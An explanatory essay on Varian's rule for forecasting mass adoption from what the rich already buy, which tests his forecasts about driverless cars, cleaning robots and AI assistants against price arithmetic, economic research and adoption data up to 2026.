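# Varian's rule: forecasting AI from what the rich already buy from people

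## What Varian said and what he predicted

Varian's rule is a shortcut for forecasting what ordinary people will own and use. The forecaster looks at what rich people have now and assumes that middle-income people will have something equivalent after a fixed number of years, and poor people some years later. The rule comes from Hal Varian, an American economist who was the founding dean of the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote two widely used microeconomics textbooks. He joined Google as chief economist in 2002, worked on the design of its advertising auctions, and retired in August 2025.

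Varian proposed the rule in an essay and a talk, in a few sentences each, and both were mostly about other things. He used different numbers in the two, and people who repeat the rule have changed it further, so his original wording matters.

### Two wordings

The more careful wording comes from Varian's *Micromultinationals Will Run the World* (2011), an essay for the magazine *Foreign Policy*. Most of it concerns small companies that can operate globally because cheap software now gives them capabilities only large corporations could once afford. Towards the end, Varian wrote that industrial robots had existed for decades but only big firms could afford them. He argued that advances in computing were making much cheaper robots possible, so physical services done by robots would get cheaper too. His rule was that forecasters should start from "what rich people have today". People on middle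 incomes would get "something equivalent" in ten years, and the poor would get it a decade later.

Varian gave different numbers two years later, in a talk to the annual meeting of the National Association for Business Economics in San Francisco on 10 September 2013. The talk was later published as *Beyond Big Data* (2014). John Naughton, a columnist for the *Observer*, transcribed the relevant passage in a blog post, *Privacy is sooo… yesterday*. In his transcription, the middle class gets "what rich people have now" after five years, and the poor get it after ten.

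The lag is the number of years the rule allows between the rich having something and another income group having it. Varian halved it for both groups between 2011 and 2013, from ten years to five and from twenty to ten. He did not explain either set of figures, and neither passage contains data from which they could be derived. They look more like round numbers meant to convey "fairly soon" and "somewhat later" than like estimates.

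The 2013 sentence also drops the word "equivalent". In 2011 Varian promised "something equivalent", meaning a cheaper product or service that is supposed to do for most people what the original does for the rich. Read literally, the 2013 sentence means that most people will get the original itself. He can't have meant that, since his examples in the talk were machines standing in for servants, but the shorter wording obscures the need to produce an equivalent, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

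As evidence, Varian told the 2013 audience that the rule had worked for radio, television, dishwashers, mobile phones, flat-screen televisions and "many other pieces of technology". The 2011 essay has a similar list that includes video recorders. These are fair examples of diffusion, the spread of a product through a population over time, but they are weak evidence for the rule because Varian chose goods that had already spread. He did not compare them with things rich people had in 1950 or 1980 that never reached anyone else. He also gave no dates, so the list supports the claim that such goods spread eventually but does not show how long they took.

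Everything on the list is also a manufactured object, whereas Varian went on to forecast the spread of personal services, which the rich buy as another person's time. The dishwasher comes closest to a precedent, because it took over a job that people had done by hand. When the Pew Research Center asked experts about AI and jobs, Varian replied, in a passage quoted on the blog Afflictor, by asking how unhappy people were that a dishwasher had replaced washing up by hand. He expected the "job displacement" of the following ten years to be just as welcome.

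### The three AI forecasts

Varian's first forecast was about chauffeurs. In the 2011 essay he wrote that within ten years middle-income drivers would be able to afford cars that drove themselves, "at least in some circumstances". In 2013 he dropped the qualification, saying everyone would have access to driverless cars "in a few more years", and added two more services. House-cleaning robots would be available "soon", and the personal assistant already existed. "That's Google Now," he said, meaning the assistant built into Google's phone software. It read a user's email, searches and location and displayed reminders about meetings, weather and traffic. He mentioned Apple's Siri as a competitor, along with IBM's Watson and an assistant that Microsoft was still developing.

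The table applies both lags to each service. The slower dates for the car are counted from the 2011 essay. All the other dates are counted from the 2013 talk, where Varian named all three services.

| What the rich buy | Equivalent Varian named | With the 2011 lag (10 and 20 years) | With the 2013 lag (5 and 10 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chauffeur | Driverless car | Middle-income people 2021, poor people 2031 | Middle-income people 2018, poor people 2023 |
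| A maid | House-cleaning robot | Middle-income people 2023, poor people 2033 | Middle-income people 2018, poor people 2023 |
| A personal assistant | Google Now, Siri and their rivals | Middle-income people 2023, poor people 2033 | Middle-income people 2018, poor people 2023 |

Varian gave an explicit timescale only for the car, ten years, so most of these years are calculated from his wording. The result depends heavily on which wording is used. A self-driving car that middle-income people could first use in 2021 would be on time by the essay and three years late by the talk. In 2011 people were going to be able to "afford" the cars, while in 2013 they would "have access" to them. A ride in a driverless taxi counts as having access much more easily than as being able to afford the car.

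The assistant prediction differs from the other two because Google Now and Siri were already on ordinary people's phones when Varian spoke, so it concerned their quality rather than their arrival. His claim was that such software already did, or would eventually do, roughly what a human assistant does for an executive.

The rule also leaves unclear when the lag starts. Rich people had employed chauffeurs for about as long as there had been cars, and maids for far longer, so someone applying either lag in 1930 would have predicted a driver for every middle-income household by 1940. For a radio or a mobile phone, the lag can start when the rich first buy one. For a personal service, it can only sensibly start when a machine substitute comes into view, and the rule doesn't specify how to identify that point. The 2011 essay addresses this in its paragraph on cheaper robots, which is a reason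 to prefer that version. The audience at the 2013 talk had to take it on trust that a substitute was in view.

Varian's three forecasts of 2013 cover only drivers, cleaners and assistants. Later retellings have added private bankers, tutors and doctors, and it would be unfair to judge him on those. The popular slogan that the middle class will have tomorrow what the rich have today is a paraphrase of his two wordings.

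### How the rule got its name and lost its numbers

The name came from Andrew McAfee, co-author with Erik Brynjolfsson of *The Second Machine Age*, who wrote about "the Varian Rule" in the *Financial Times* in April 2015. In the part of the article that Afflictor reproduces, McAfee called the rule perhaps his favourite of the many things he had learned from Varian, and wrote, "This works." He argued that someone who had used it a few years earlier would have foreseen Uber and the worldwide spread of smartphones. He thought it worked because technical progress makes expensive goods and services cheap quite quickly, and so speeds up their spread.

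McAfee picked both of his examples after they had succeeded, so they reveal little about how often the method fails. Uber is also an awkward example because its passengers in 2015 still had a human driver, whom they hired through an app for a quarter of an hour instead of keeping on the payroll. When McAfee asked what the rich had that would spread next, he pointed to the people who made deliveries every evening to the apartment blocks of San Francisco's technology workers. So the article that named the rule relied partly on services becoming cheaper because many customers share a person's time, without a machine replacing anyone. Varian's three forecasts do not rely on this kind of sharing.

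Within a few weeks of getting its name, the rule was circulating in different versions. McAfee quoted the first half of the 2011 sentence, which gives no lag. Three days after the article appeared, Paul Krugman used the rule in the *New York Times* to explain the Apple Watch. He turned it into a claim about demand by saying that affluent people will *want* something like what only the truly rich can afford now. Later that month, Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, attacked the rule in an *Observer* article, *Facebook isn't a charity. The poor will pay by surrendering their data*. He used the version with lags of five and ten years.

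The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly spread a version that departs further from the original. In his book *WTF?: What's the Future and Why It's Up to Us* (2017), he recalled Varian telling him over dinner to "just look at what rich people do today". Both of Varian's published wordings use "have" instead of "do". O'Reilly attributes the change to Varian himself, so it may only have been how Varian phrased the idea in conversation. Carl Shapiro, Varian's former student and co-author, who had just come from President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, was also at the dinner and seemed horrified. O'Reilly understood why someone might hear a heartless libertarian sentiment in the remark, but on reflection he thought it made sense.

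The new verb extends the rule to habits as well as possessions. O'Reilly's examples include eating in restaurants, once a pastime of the wealthy, and touring Europe, which young aristocrats once did on the grand tour and football hooligans now do to follow their teams. When the podcaster Tim Ferriss asked him what would spread next, he said experiences, such as unusual travel and new kinds of food and learning. He gave no dates and claimed less for the rule than McAfee had, calling it a "tool for thinking and seeing". That use is defensible, but it makes the rule nearly impossible to disprove, because a habit can spread at any speed and in almost any diluted form and still count.

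In the same chapter, O'Reilly writes that the rich still live in a world of house calls and personal tutoring. He is arguing that people buy more personal attention as their incomes rise and that this kind of work will continue to employ humans, not predicting machine doctors.

### Earlier versions

Varian had tried the idea on companies before he tried it on households. For the firm's tenth anniversary he wrote a post on its official blog, Google's *The democratization of data* (2008), in which he observed that technology had traditionally trickled down from large firms to small ones. Fifteen years earlier only big retailers could afford cash registers that tracked inventory; by 2008 the smallest shop could do it on a PC. A decade earlier only multinationals had systems for videoconferencing and document sharing, and now start-ups with a handful of staff had them too. To forecast what small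 businesses would get next, one had only to ask what big companies could do that small ones could not yet afford. (The verb in that question, as it happens, is "do".)

He offered four answers: expert advice on demand, up-to-date market data, controlled experiments with advertising, and sales in many countries. The first is the closest he came in any of these texts to predicting cheap professional advice. He expected small firms to buy it "via the Internet", but did not say whether a person or a program would provide it. He did not say how long any of this would take, though his two past examples took ten and fifteen years, which fits the 2011 figures better than those of 2013. The post is also openly promotional. It presents Google Docs and Google Trends as the small firm's equivalents, much as Google Now would be presented five years later as everyone's personal assistant. Google, Varian's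 employer, sold several of the things whose success he was predicting, or gave them away in order to sell advertising.

Forecasting from the habits of the rich predates Varian's rule. In *The Symmetrical Family*, the sociologists Young and Willmott (1973) used historical evidence and a survey of work and leisure in the London region to speculate about the future of family life. They called the mechanism "stratified diffusion". As tutor2u's *Families*, a guide for sociology students, summarises it, new patterns of family life begin among people of higher status and move down the social scale until they become the norm. Young and Willmott used the idea just as O'Reilly would later use his version of the rule. They saw that rich businessmen were spending their leisure apart from their wives, for instance on the golf course, and predicted that families in general would do the same.

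It did not happen, and according to tutor2u the two men admitted this. The dictionary entry *family, symmetrical* reports little empirical support even for the previous stage, in which husbands and wives were supposed to be converging on similar roles at home and at work. One failed forecast does not refute the method, but this one is more informative than the smartphone because the forecasters committed themselves in advance. It also suggests a weakness in the "do" version. Most people would take a cheap dishwasher, but there was never much reason to think that they wanted a managing director's marriage.

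The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a more ambitious claim in the third chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty*, a chapter that a magazine reprinted as *The Common Sense of Progress* (1960). He argued that relatively poor people in America and western Europe could by then have a car, a refrigerator, a radio or a trip by aeroplane because richer people had earlier bought the same things as luxuries. What looks like waste by the few, he wrote, is "payment for the experimentation with a style of living" that many will share later. He thought the rich made it easier for others to follow by trying new things first, and that a planned economy that wanted to advance as fast would have to appoint people to do the same.

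This is an argument about causes, and Hayek was using it to defend inequality. Varian's rule requires only that the rich come first and the rest follow, and it would work equally well if early luxury buyers contributed nothing to the later fall in price. Hayek didn't say how many years the lag would be, but he thought it tends to shrink over time, as producers find more profit in serving the mass of people than in catering to the rich. That would be a reason to expect shorter lags in later decades, though hardly a halving between 2011 and 2013.

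Near the end of the chapter, Hayek made an exception for some amenities of the few, which he wrote would never be available to all. He thought it "clearly impossible" for everyone to have "personal services", and counted these among the advantages that progress takes away from the wealthy. He did not explain the impossibility, but a society in which every household employed a full-time driver, a maid and a secretary would need more servants than it has people. Varian's three AI forecasts all concern personal services, so they avoid Hayek's objection only if a machine does the work well enough to count as the "something equivalent" of the 2011 essay.

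## How a luxury becomes affordable

Varian listed goods that had spread but wrote little about why they did, except to remark in 2011 that advances in computing were making robots cheaper. A luxury can reach the middle class in three ways: incomes rise until people can pay for it, its price falls, or someone sells it in portions small enough for an ordinary budget. These work at very different speeds.

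Suppose a personal assistant costs $60,000 a year and a middle-income household will spend $600 a year on one. The assistant costs 100 times what the household will spend. If the price stayed the same while the household's income grew by 2% a year, and the household kept setting aside the same share of its income, it could hire an assistant after about 230 years. Any lag Varian had in mind was much shorter than that, so nearly all of the change has to come from a lower price.

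For a price that falls at a steady rate, the arithmetic is:

lag = ln(price ratio) / annual rate of decline in logs

The price ratio here is 100, and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. If the price drops by a fraction f each year, its rate of decline in logs is −ln(1 − f). A ten-year lag, as in the 2011 essay, requires a rate of 0.46, or a price drop of about 37% a year. The five-year lag in the 2013 talk requires a rate of 0.92, or a drop of about 60% a year. Income growth of 2% adds only 0.02 to the denominator, so it barely shortens the lag.

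These are steep falls even by the standards of computing. In *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Danco (2025) writes that a transistor cost roughly a dollar in 1965 and has improved a billionfold since. Over sixty years, that is an average price fall of about 29% a year, and at that pace a hundredfold fall takes a little over thirteen years. Even with the longer of Varian's two lags, the assistant's price would have to fall faster than the transistor's did.

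By the same arithmetic, Varian's ten-year lag for the poor looks too long. If a poor household could spend $150 a year, the price would have to fall by another factor of four, which takes three years at 37% a year. For the lag to be ten years, either the price would have to fall much more slowly once middle-income people were buying, or the poor household would have to have only $6 a year to spend.

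### Selling the service in slices

Slicing can make a luxury affordable even if its price doesn't fall. A full-time assistant who costs $60,000 a year and works roughly 2,000 hours costs about $30 an hour. At that rate, $600 buys 20 hours a year, or about 23 minutes a week. Uber, McAfee's example, sliced the chauffeur's service into single rides, whereas someone who employs a chauffeur also pays for the hours spent waiting at the kerb. According to the blog post *Remaking the Servant Economy*, Uber launched with the idea of becoming "everyone's private driver".

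The saving comes from cutting out idle time, and a company can make it only once. When a driver has passengers all day, the fare can't fall further unless the driver earns less or somebody else pays. According to the same post, venture capitalists subsidised platforms of this kind for some years. O'Reilly's *Rewriting the Rules*, a later chapter of his 2017 book, describes the fare as a balance between a price low enough to attract passengers and one high enough to attract drivers. It adds that Uber pushed fares lower because it wanted to crush the taxi industry and compete with Lyft. O'Reilly suspected that drivers' pay would have to rise over time, because passengers notice how good the drivers are.

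Slicing also suits some services better than others. A single ride is useful on its own, but an assistant is useful largely because he or she knows the employer's affairs, and 23 minutes a week may not be enough even to keep up with them.

### Varian on the cost of software

Varian came closest to explaining the falling price in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* (2019), a chapter he wrote for a 2017 conference on the economics of AI. The chapter is about firms rather than households and does not state the rule, but it sets out most of the economics that the rule depends on.

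Software, he writes, is "costly to produce and cheap to reproduce". Its fixed cost is high, and its marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit once the product exists, is low. Suppose an assistant program costs $1 billion a year to develop and maintain, plus $100 a year to run for each customer. (These figures are invented too.) With about 17,000 customers, each would have to pay about $60,000 a year to cover the costs, as much as for a human assistant. With two million customers, each would have to pay $600, so the price falls a hundredfold when the number of customers doubles about seven times.

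Learning by doing, the tendency of unit cost to fall as cumulative output grows, is far slower. Varian estimates that unit cost falls by roughly 10 to 25% with each doubling of cumulative output. At 20%, a hundredfold fall takes about 21 doublings, which means multiplying cumulative output by about two million. To do that in ten years, producers would have to double their cumulative output roughly every six months. At 10%, they would need 44 doublings. Varian adds that a firm has to invest in learning from its experience, and that a company can hold huge amounts of data and get nothing from it. Ordinary learning is therefore too slow for the rule's timetable, which depends on a marginal cost close to zero.

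A low marginal cost helps ordinary buyers only if they can get the product and sellers pass on the saving. Cloud computing improves access by letting companies that once had to buy a data centre rent one by the hour. This turns a fixed cost into a variable one, so small customers can start small. Varian's example is an oil-change shop that would like to greet returning customers by name, using a database that links number plates to service records. A single shop could not afford to write the software, but an outside developer could sell it to every shop as a phone app for very little.

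Competition can pass the saving on to customers. Varian observed that all the major cloud providers charged about a tenth of a cent to recognise an image, and he thought that standardised services could easily fall into "Bertrand-like price cutting", in which firms with identical products undercut one another until the price is close to marginal cost. With the invented figures, a price war would cut the assistant's price to about $100 a year, and no firm would recover the billion dollars. Firms therefore have good reason to make their products different, and Varian expected them to compete on speed and capability and to charge more for better versions. The rich would then still have a better assistant than everyone else, even after the cheap one had spread.

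He also pointed out that developers update almost all software continually, so much of its fixed cost recurs every year instead of being paid once. To double its hardware capacity, a provider has to install about twice as many machines. An AI assistant uses some of that capacity every time it answers, so the marginal cost of an answer is low but not zero.

### Why a person stays expensive

None of this helps with a human assistant, because serving a second full-time customer takes a second assistant. The figure of 230 years was too low, since it held the assistant's pay at $60,000 while everyone else's rose. If assistants' pay also grows by 2% a year, the price rises as fast as the buyer's income, so the denominator of the formula is zero and the household can never afford an assistant. A typical earner can never hire another typical earner full time, because it would take the buyer's entire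 income. Only the ratio between the two incomes matters, and it doesn't change when both grow at the same rate.

The economist William Baumol described the general problem in the 1960s, when he investigated why so many orchestras, theatres and opera companies were running out of money. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes as it ever did. But musicians can take other jobs, so their pay has to keep up with that of workers whose output has grown. The relative price of a service therefore rises when its productivity grows slowly, an effect called cost disease. In Danco's present-day example, a technician who can earn $150 an hour installing air conditioning in data centres won't accept less for mending a household's unit, although that repair has nothing to do with AI.

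Danco also recalls Agatha Christie's remark that she had never expected to be rich enough to own a car or poor enough to have no servants. He writes that the average middle-class American household can now afford a new car lease every two years but has to split the cost of a nanny with its neighbours.

He concedes that the string quartet is an odd example, because recordings have brought the cost of listening to music close to zero. This exception to Baumol's argument helps Varian's case. A violinist's time never got cheaper, but recordings were a good enough substitute for most purposes, and their marginal cost was tiny. AI could do the same for driving or secretarial work, making the price of these services follow the cost of computing instead of wages. Cost disease strengthens the incentive to find such substitutes, because they become more valuable as human labor gets more expensive.

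But software has to do almost all of the assistant's work before the household can afford it. One per cent of a $60,000 assistant's time costs $600, which is the household's whole budget. If software did 95% of the job, paying a person to do the rest would still cost at least $3,000 a year. Danco expects governments to insist in many industries that a person perform or approve some part of the work. He quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who speculated that whoever does the last 1% could see their wages rise steeply because the rest of the work depends on them, until a machine can do that part too.

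### What more output cannot spread

Hayek thought that personal services would stay with the few, and the economist Roy Harrod had made a similar point two years earlier, in a short 1958 essay. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, recounts how Harrod distinguished "democratic wealth", which everyone can eventually have, from "oligarchic wealth", which the majority never can. Harrod's examples of oligarchic wealth were homes in the most desirable part of New York, old master paintings, and mansions and private parks that take a great deal of personal service to run.

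These examples have less in common than Harrod supposed. Nobody can produce another old master, but a mansion needs servants only until machines can do their work. Fred Hirsch gave a more useful version of Harrod's distinction in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). His "material economy", the part in which output per worker can keep rising, includes services that producers can mechanise "without deterioration in quality as it appears to the consumer". By that definition, a chauffeur belongs to oligarchic wealth only until passengers think a machine drives as well. Hirsch's condition is close to Varian's "something equivalent", and it doesn't settle how many buyers will mind that no person is there.

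The rest of Harrod's list stays out of reach whatever AI can do. Hirsch coined the term "positional good", which usually means a good, such as a status symbol, whose value depends on others not having it, so it cannot spread to everyone. Tyssedal argues that Hirsch used the term more broadly, for scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed unless their quality drops. These include beautiful landscapes, suburban land and leadership jobs, which people may want for their own sake. Hirsch also gives the example of an undiscovered holiday resort, which may be as beautiful as ever after the crowds arrive but is no longer undiscovered.

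When more people can afford to compete for such a good, it gets crowded, its price goes up, or the contest for it gets longer, as when candidates need more years of education to reach the same jobs. A contributor to Econlib argues that the average American house may now stand in a better community than most prosperous neighbourhoods of a century ago, but that there are no more top locations than before, and they become disproportionately expensive as people get richer.

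Many personal services mix the two kinds of value. An assistant who keeps a diary in order does work that software can do for everybody. An assistant who gets the employer a table at a fully booked restaurant is taking it from someone else, and if every household had software trying for the same table, there would still be only one. Tutoring is similar when parents buy it to get a child into a selective school, because cheap software can spread the learning but can't create more places at the school.

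### From rich buyers to mass buyers

*The Rise of Mass Consumption Societies* (Matsuyama, 2002) presents a formal model of how goods pass from the rich to everyone else. In the model, industries take off one after another. As productivity in an industry improves, more households can afford its product, and the larger market improves productivity further through learning by doing. This requires incomes that are neither too equal nor too unequal. A costly new industry needs some rich households as its first customers, and it needs other households with incomes close enough to theirs to buy next and keep its costs falling.

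In Matsuyama's model, costs fall because people buy. In *The Macroeconomics of Model T* (Foellmi, Wuergler and Zweimüller, 2013), a firm has to invent the cheap version. Firms can either develop a new luxury for the rich or find a way to mass-produce an existing one at lower quality. The standard example is the Model T of 1908, which Ford designed as a cheap and fairly basic car. When outsiders can compete, they develop all the mass versions, because a firm already selling the luxury has less to gain. A wider gap between rich and poor raises what the rich will pay for novelties, which shifts research from cheap versions to new luxuries. If quality keeps improving, the mass product in the model can end up better than the original luxury.

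Foellmi and colleagues give some of the dates that Varian left out. Cars took 16 years to go from 1% of American households in 1908 to 50% in 1924. Refrigerators took 13 years from 1925, and computers about 20 from around 1980. Television took only five from 1948, after a wartime freeze on manufacturing had ended. Ten years is therefore optimistic but not absurd, while only television, an exceptional case, supports five. Counting from 1% also favors the rule, because it leaves out the years before a product reached that level. The first American car company dates from 1893, 15 years before the Model T.

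None of these goods needed a hundredfold fall in price. Ford had built more than 15 million Model Ts by 1927, which is between ten and eleven doublings from the first 10,000. If each doubling cut the cost by 20%, the cost would have fallen to about a tenth. A tenfold fall can make a car much more affordable, but it would leave the $60,000 assistant at $6,000.

However, Jaravel (2018), in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, used barcode records of American households' purchases between 2004 and 2015 and found that prices rose 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the poorest fifth than for the richest fifth, which adds up to about 7% over the period. The gap was 0.88 points once he allowed for the greater variety of new products on offer to the rich, and 0.37 points in separate data covering everything households buy, including services.

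Jaravel argues that spending by richer households was growing faster, so firms launched more products for them, and the extra competition held down the prices of what those households already bought. To test whether demand was the cause, he used changes in the size of age, education, racial and regional groups, which have different shopping habits. Where demand grew one percentage point faster, prices of existing products rose 0.42 percentage points a year more slowly. He estimates that this effect accounts for more than half of the inflation gap.

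This is evidence against the assumption that innovation for the rich soon benefits everyone, but not against diffusion itself. In one of Jaravel's examples, organic spinach cost 60% more than ordinary spinach in 2004 and only 7% more in 2015. Richer households gained first because they were the ones buying it, but by 2015 almost anyone who bought spinach could have afforded the organic kind. His finding matters more where rich and poor people buy entirely different things, because a cheaper luxury doesn't help people who never switch to it.

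Newer work with similar data does find goods moving down the income scale, though slowly. *Transforming Luxuries into Necessities* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) followed firms' products for twelve years after each firm entered a narrow category such as yogurt or shampoo. The buyers' average position in the income distribution fell by about four percentiles, and prices fell by about 21% after inflation, or roughly 2% a year. At that rate, a hundredfold fall would take more than 230 years, about as long as the household in the example would wait for its income to grow. Shampoo never needed to become a hundred times cheaper, but ordinary competition and improvement in consumer goods evidently lower prices far more slowly than 37% a year.

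Du and colleagues also found that firms selling mostly to richer customers applied for four to six times as many patents per dollar of sales as other firms. Firms more exposed to inequality tended to patent less, chiefly those that relied on poorer customers. This bias toward richer customers may matter less for AI assistants than for groceries, because a developer that has built an assistant for executives can offer it to poorer households for little more than the cost of the computing. It could still affect which tasks developers work on first, since managing an executive's diary and handling a poor household's benefit claims require different software.

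## Whether the driver, the cleaner and the assistant arrived

Varian did not specify how much of the job a machine has to do, at what price, or for how many people, so anyone scoring his forecasts has to fill in the gaps. A reasonable standard is that half of middle-income American households use a machine that does the main part of the job with no person attending it. Foellmi and colleagues also used half as their endpoint for cars and refrigerators. A machine cleaner or assistant should cost near the $600 a year in the earlier example, and a driverless ride should cost no more than one with a human driver. The due dates here follow the 2011 lag, the more generous of the two, which gives 2021 for the car and 2023 for the cleaner and the assistant.

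Varian could fairly reply that he never promised this much. "Something equivalent" can mean a machine that does a tenth of the job, and "at least in some circumstances" could cover use in a single suburb. But on the loosest reading, all three forecasts had come true before he made them. In 2011 Ford was already selling cars that could steer themselves into a parking space. By 2013 the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, had been in the shops for eleven years, and Google Now was on people's phones. On that reading the forecasts can't fail, but they also give no information about the future.

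### The goods that did not make the list

Mobile phones and dishwashers, both on Varian's list of successes, spread at very different speeds. CTIA, the American wireless industry's association, counted about 5 million mobile subscriptions in 1990 and about 110 million in 2000, a rise from roughly 2 to 39 for every 100 people, which fits a ten-year lag well enough. Dishwashers, the closer precedent for chauffeurs and maids, took much longer. American shops were selling electric ones for the home in the 1930s, but the federal government's surveys of household energy use found them in only a little over a third of homes in 1980 and about half in 1997. Someone who saw one in a rich family's kitchen in 1937 and expected them to be common within ten years would have been wrong by half a century.

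Both goods did at least spread, which is how they got onto the list, but many luxuries never did. From 1976 rich travellers could cross the Atlantic on Concorde in about three and a half hours. Anyone applying the 2011 lags in 1980 would have expected middle-income passengers to fly at twice the speed of sound by 1990, and poor ones by 2000. Instead, British Airways and Air France retired the aircraft in 2003, which ended supersonic travel for rich passengers too. Private aeroplanes and yachts have existed for longer than Concorde and still have no mass-market equivalent. If a forecaster picks 100 luxuries and 20 of them spread, the method is wrong four times out of five, but the forecaster still has 20 successes to cite.

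The rule also misses things that reached everybody without passing through rich households. Varian described one in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Google's Hal Varian* (2018). Satellite navigation units once cost thousands of dollars, and only truckers and logistics firms could use them. Phone makers later built the same function into every handset at no extra charge. A forecaster had to watch haulage companies to predict that, so the example fits the 2008 version of Varian's idea, about large and small firms, better than the one about households. Web search, the main product of Varian's employer, is another example, because it was free to everyone from the start.

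In the same conversation Varian cited research by the economist James Bessen on the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 American census. Automation had eliminated only one of them, the lift operator, and receptionists and security staff took over much of that work. This record is discouraging for forecasts that machines will replace chauffeurs and maids, but Varian's test is easier to meet, because chauffeurs can keep their jobs while everyone else rides in driverless taxis.

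### The driver

In October 2020, a few months before the 2021 deadline, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Middle-income residents there could therefore ride in a self-driving car "in some circumstances" by the deadline, but hardly anyone elsewhere could.

In *Intelligent Technology*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Varian (2016) blamed the delay on the randomness of human drivers and pedestrians, without which he said self-driving cars would already be here. He suggested reserving lanes for autonomous vehicles. In 2018 he complained of "those pesky humans" and predicted that the cars would come first to the most uniform environments, with New York City among the hardest. Blaming other road users is a weak excuse, because coping with them is most of what a chauffeur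 does. But his prediction about the order of events was good, and the wide, dry streets of suburban Phoenix were the sort of place he had in mind.

Robotaxi use took off late but then grew quickly. Human Progress, a website that documents improvements in living standards, puts Waymo at roughly 10,000 paid rides a week in 2023 and about 500,000 in 2026, across ten American cities. By September the service had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and in October Waymo dropped the waiting list in three of them (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). The data firm YipitData estimated that robotaxis took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*).

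Waymo provides a tiny share of America's car trips. If each vehicle makes 1.9 trips a day, as Human Progress assumes, the country's roughly 280 million vehicles would make about 3.7 billion trips a week. Waymo's half a million would be about one in 7,500 of those. Human Progress does not expect mass adoption before 2030, and its forecast for the early 2030s holds only if rides grow fivefold every year, whereas they roughly doubled over the year to spring 2026.

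Growth has been slower in California, where regulators publish the numbers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 1.53 million rides in September, about 357,000 a week and 50% more than a year earlier. But the third-quarter total was 3% lower than the second-quarter total, partly because Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months.

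The fares have not yet undercut human drivers. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reported average prices in and around San Francisco from a study of nearly 95,000 rides between late November 2025 and 1 January 2026:

| Service | Average fare | Person in the car besides the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | None |
| Uber | $17.47 | Driver |
| Lyft | $15.47 | Driver |
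| Tesla | $8.17 | Safety monitor |

Waymo cost 13% more than Uber and 27% more than Lyft, though its prices had been falling while theirs rose. Tesla was probably selling its rides at a loss, since it was still paying someone to sit in the car. At Waymo's average fare, commuting both ways on 250 working days would cost about $9,800 a year. Selling a chauffeur's work by the ride had already brought the price down this far with human drivers, and Waymo has yet to lower it further by removing the driver. Rides with Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, could also cost more than an Uber, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026).

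Part of the reason may be that Waymo pays for many miles driven without a passenger, even though it doesn't pay a chauffeur to wait. Hubbard found that its cars had no rider for 47.9% of the miles they drove in California in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. They also stopped for help from remote staff about four times in every 100 rides.

Better-off passengers can already pay for extra benefits. In June 2026 Waymo introduced an invitation-only membership whose benefits include moving ahead of other passengers in the queue for a car (Waymo, 2026). It costs $29.99 a month (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). Priority in the queue is a positional good, since not every passenger can go first.

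### The cleaner

In 2013 Varian expected house-cleaning robots "soon". He can't have meant the Roomba, which the American firm iRobot had already launched in 2002 for $199. Robot vacuums are now ordinary household goods, and many can mop, empty their own dust and wash their own pads. In 2025 the Chinese manufacturer Roborock began selling one for about $2,600 with a small arm that could pick up a sock. But people still have to clean the bathroom and kitchen, do the laundry and make the beds.

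A machine for the rest of the house is only starting to appear. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first deliveries due in 2026. For chores NEO could not do by itself, the owner could book a 1X employee to control it remotely, so some early customers would still be paying for a person's time. Renting NEO costs about $6,000 a year, which is ten times the budget in the earlier example and would pay for a human cleaner at $30 an hour for nearly four hours a week.

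By 2018 Varian had become much more cautious. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that a robot able to do everything a hotel maid does "would be very hard" to build, because room layouts differ so much. He said that with several million dollars and several years, engineers could automate any one of a gardener's tasks, but that automating them all would be extremely difficult. His interviewer, the economist Peter Orszag, objected that the military already had drones that could enter an unfamiliar house and map it. Varian asked what the army had paid for them. He conceded that automation would probably reach such places eventually, but said it would not happen overnight.

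Private homes vary at least as much as hotel rooms, so his argument applies at least as strongly to the forecast he had made five years earlier. Varian did not mention that forecast, and he could have defended it by lowering the standard for an equivalent. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2018) reported that, speaking in Sydney later in 2018, he called humanoid robots an inefficient design and noted that washing machines, dishwashers and vacuum cleaners do not work the way people do. That is sensible engineering advice, but if a set of separate appliances counts as the equivalent of a maid, many middle-income families had one by 1970, and there was nothing left to forecast in 2013.

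Varian made a more damaging remark in the New York conversation. He said that demography was the only social science that could predict a decade or two ahead, and that nobody really knew where technology would be in 10 or 20 years, which are the same two lags he used in his 2011 essay.

### The assistant

Varian's example of a personal assistant that already existed was Google Now. Google launched it in 2012, began replacing it with Google Assistant in 2016, and later started moving phone users to Gemini, its AI chatbot. By 2016, Varian had also pushed back his timing, writing in *Intelligent Technology* that only the wealthy could afford an executive assistant and that everyone would have a digital one "in the future".

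The 2016 article lists the digital assistant's tasks, which were to search large amounts of information, arrange meetings by communicating with other assistants, keep records, find data and plan trips. Google Now mostly displayed reminders. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could answer questions and draft documents for free, but it could not access anyone's calendar. Software that acts on a user's behalf reached a mass audience later. In July 2026 Google's chief executive singled out two such features of the Gemini app, a Daily Brief and a personal agent named Gemini Spark (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). In December OpenAI extended Dots, an always-on agent, to paying users worldwide.

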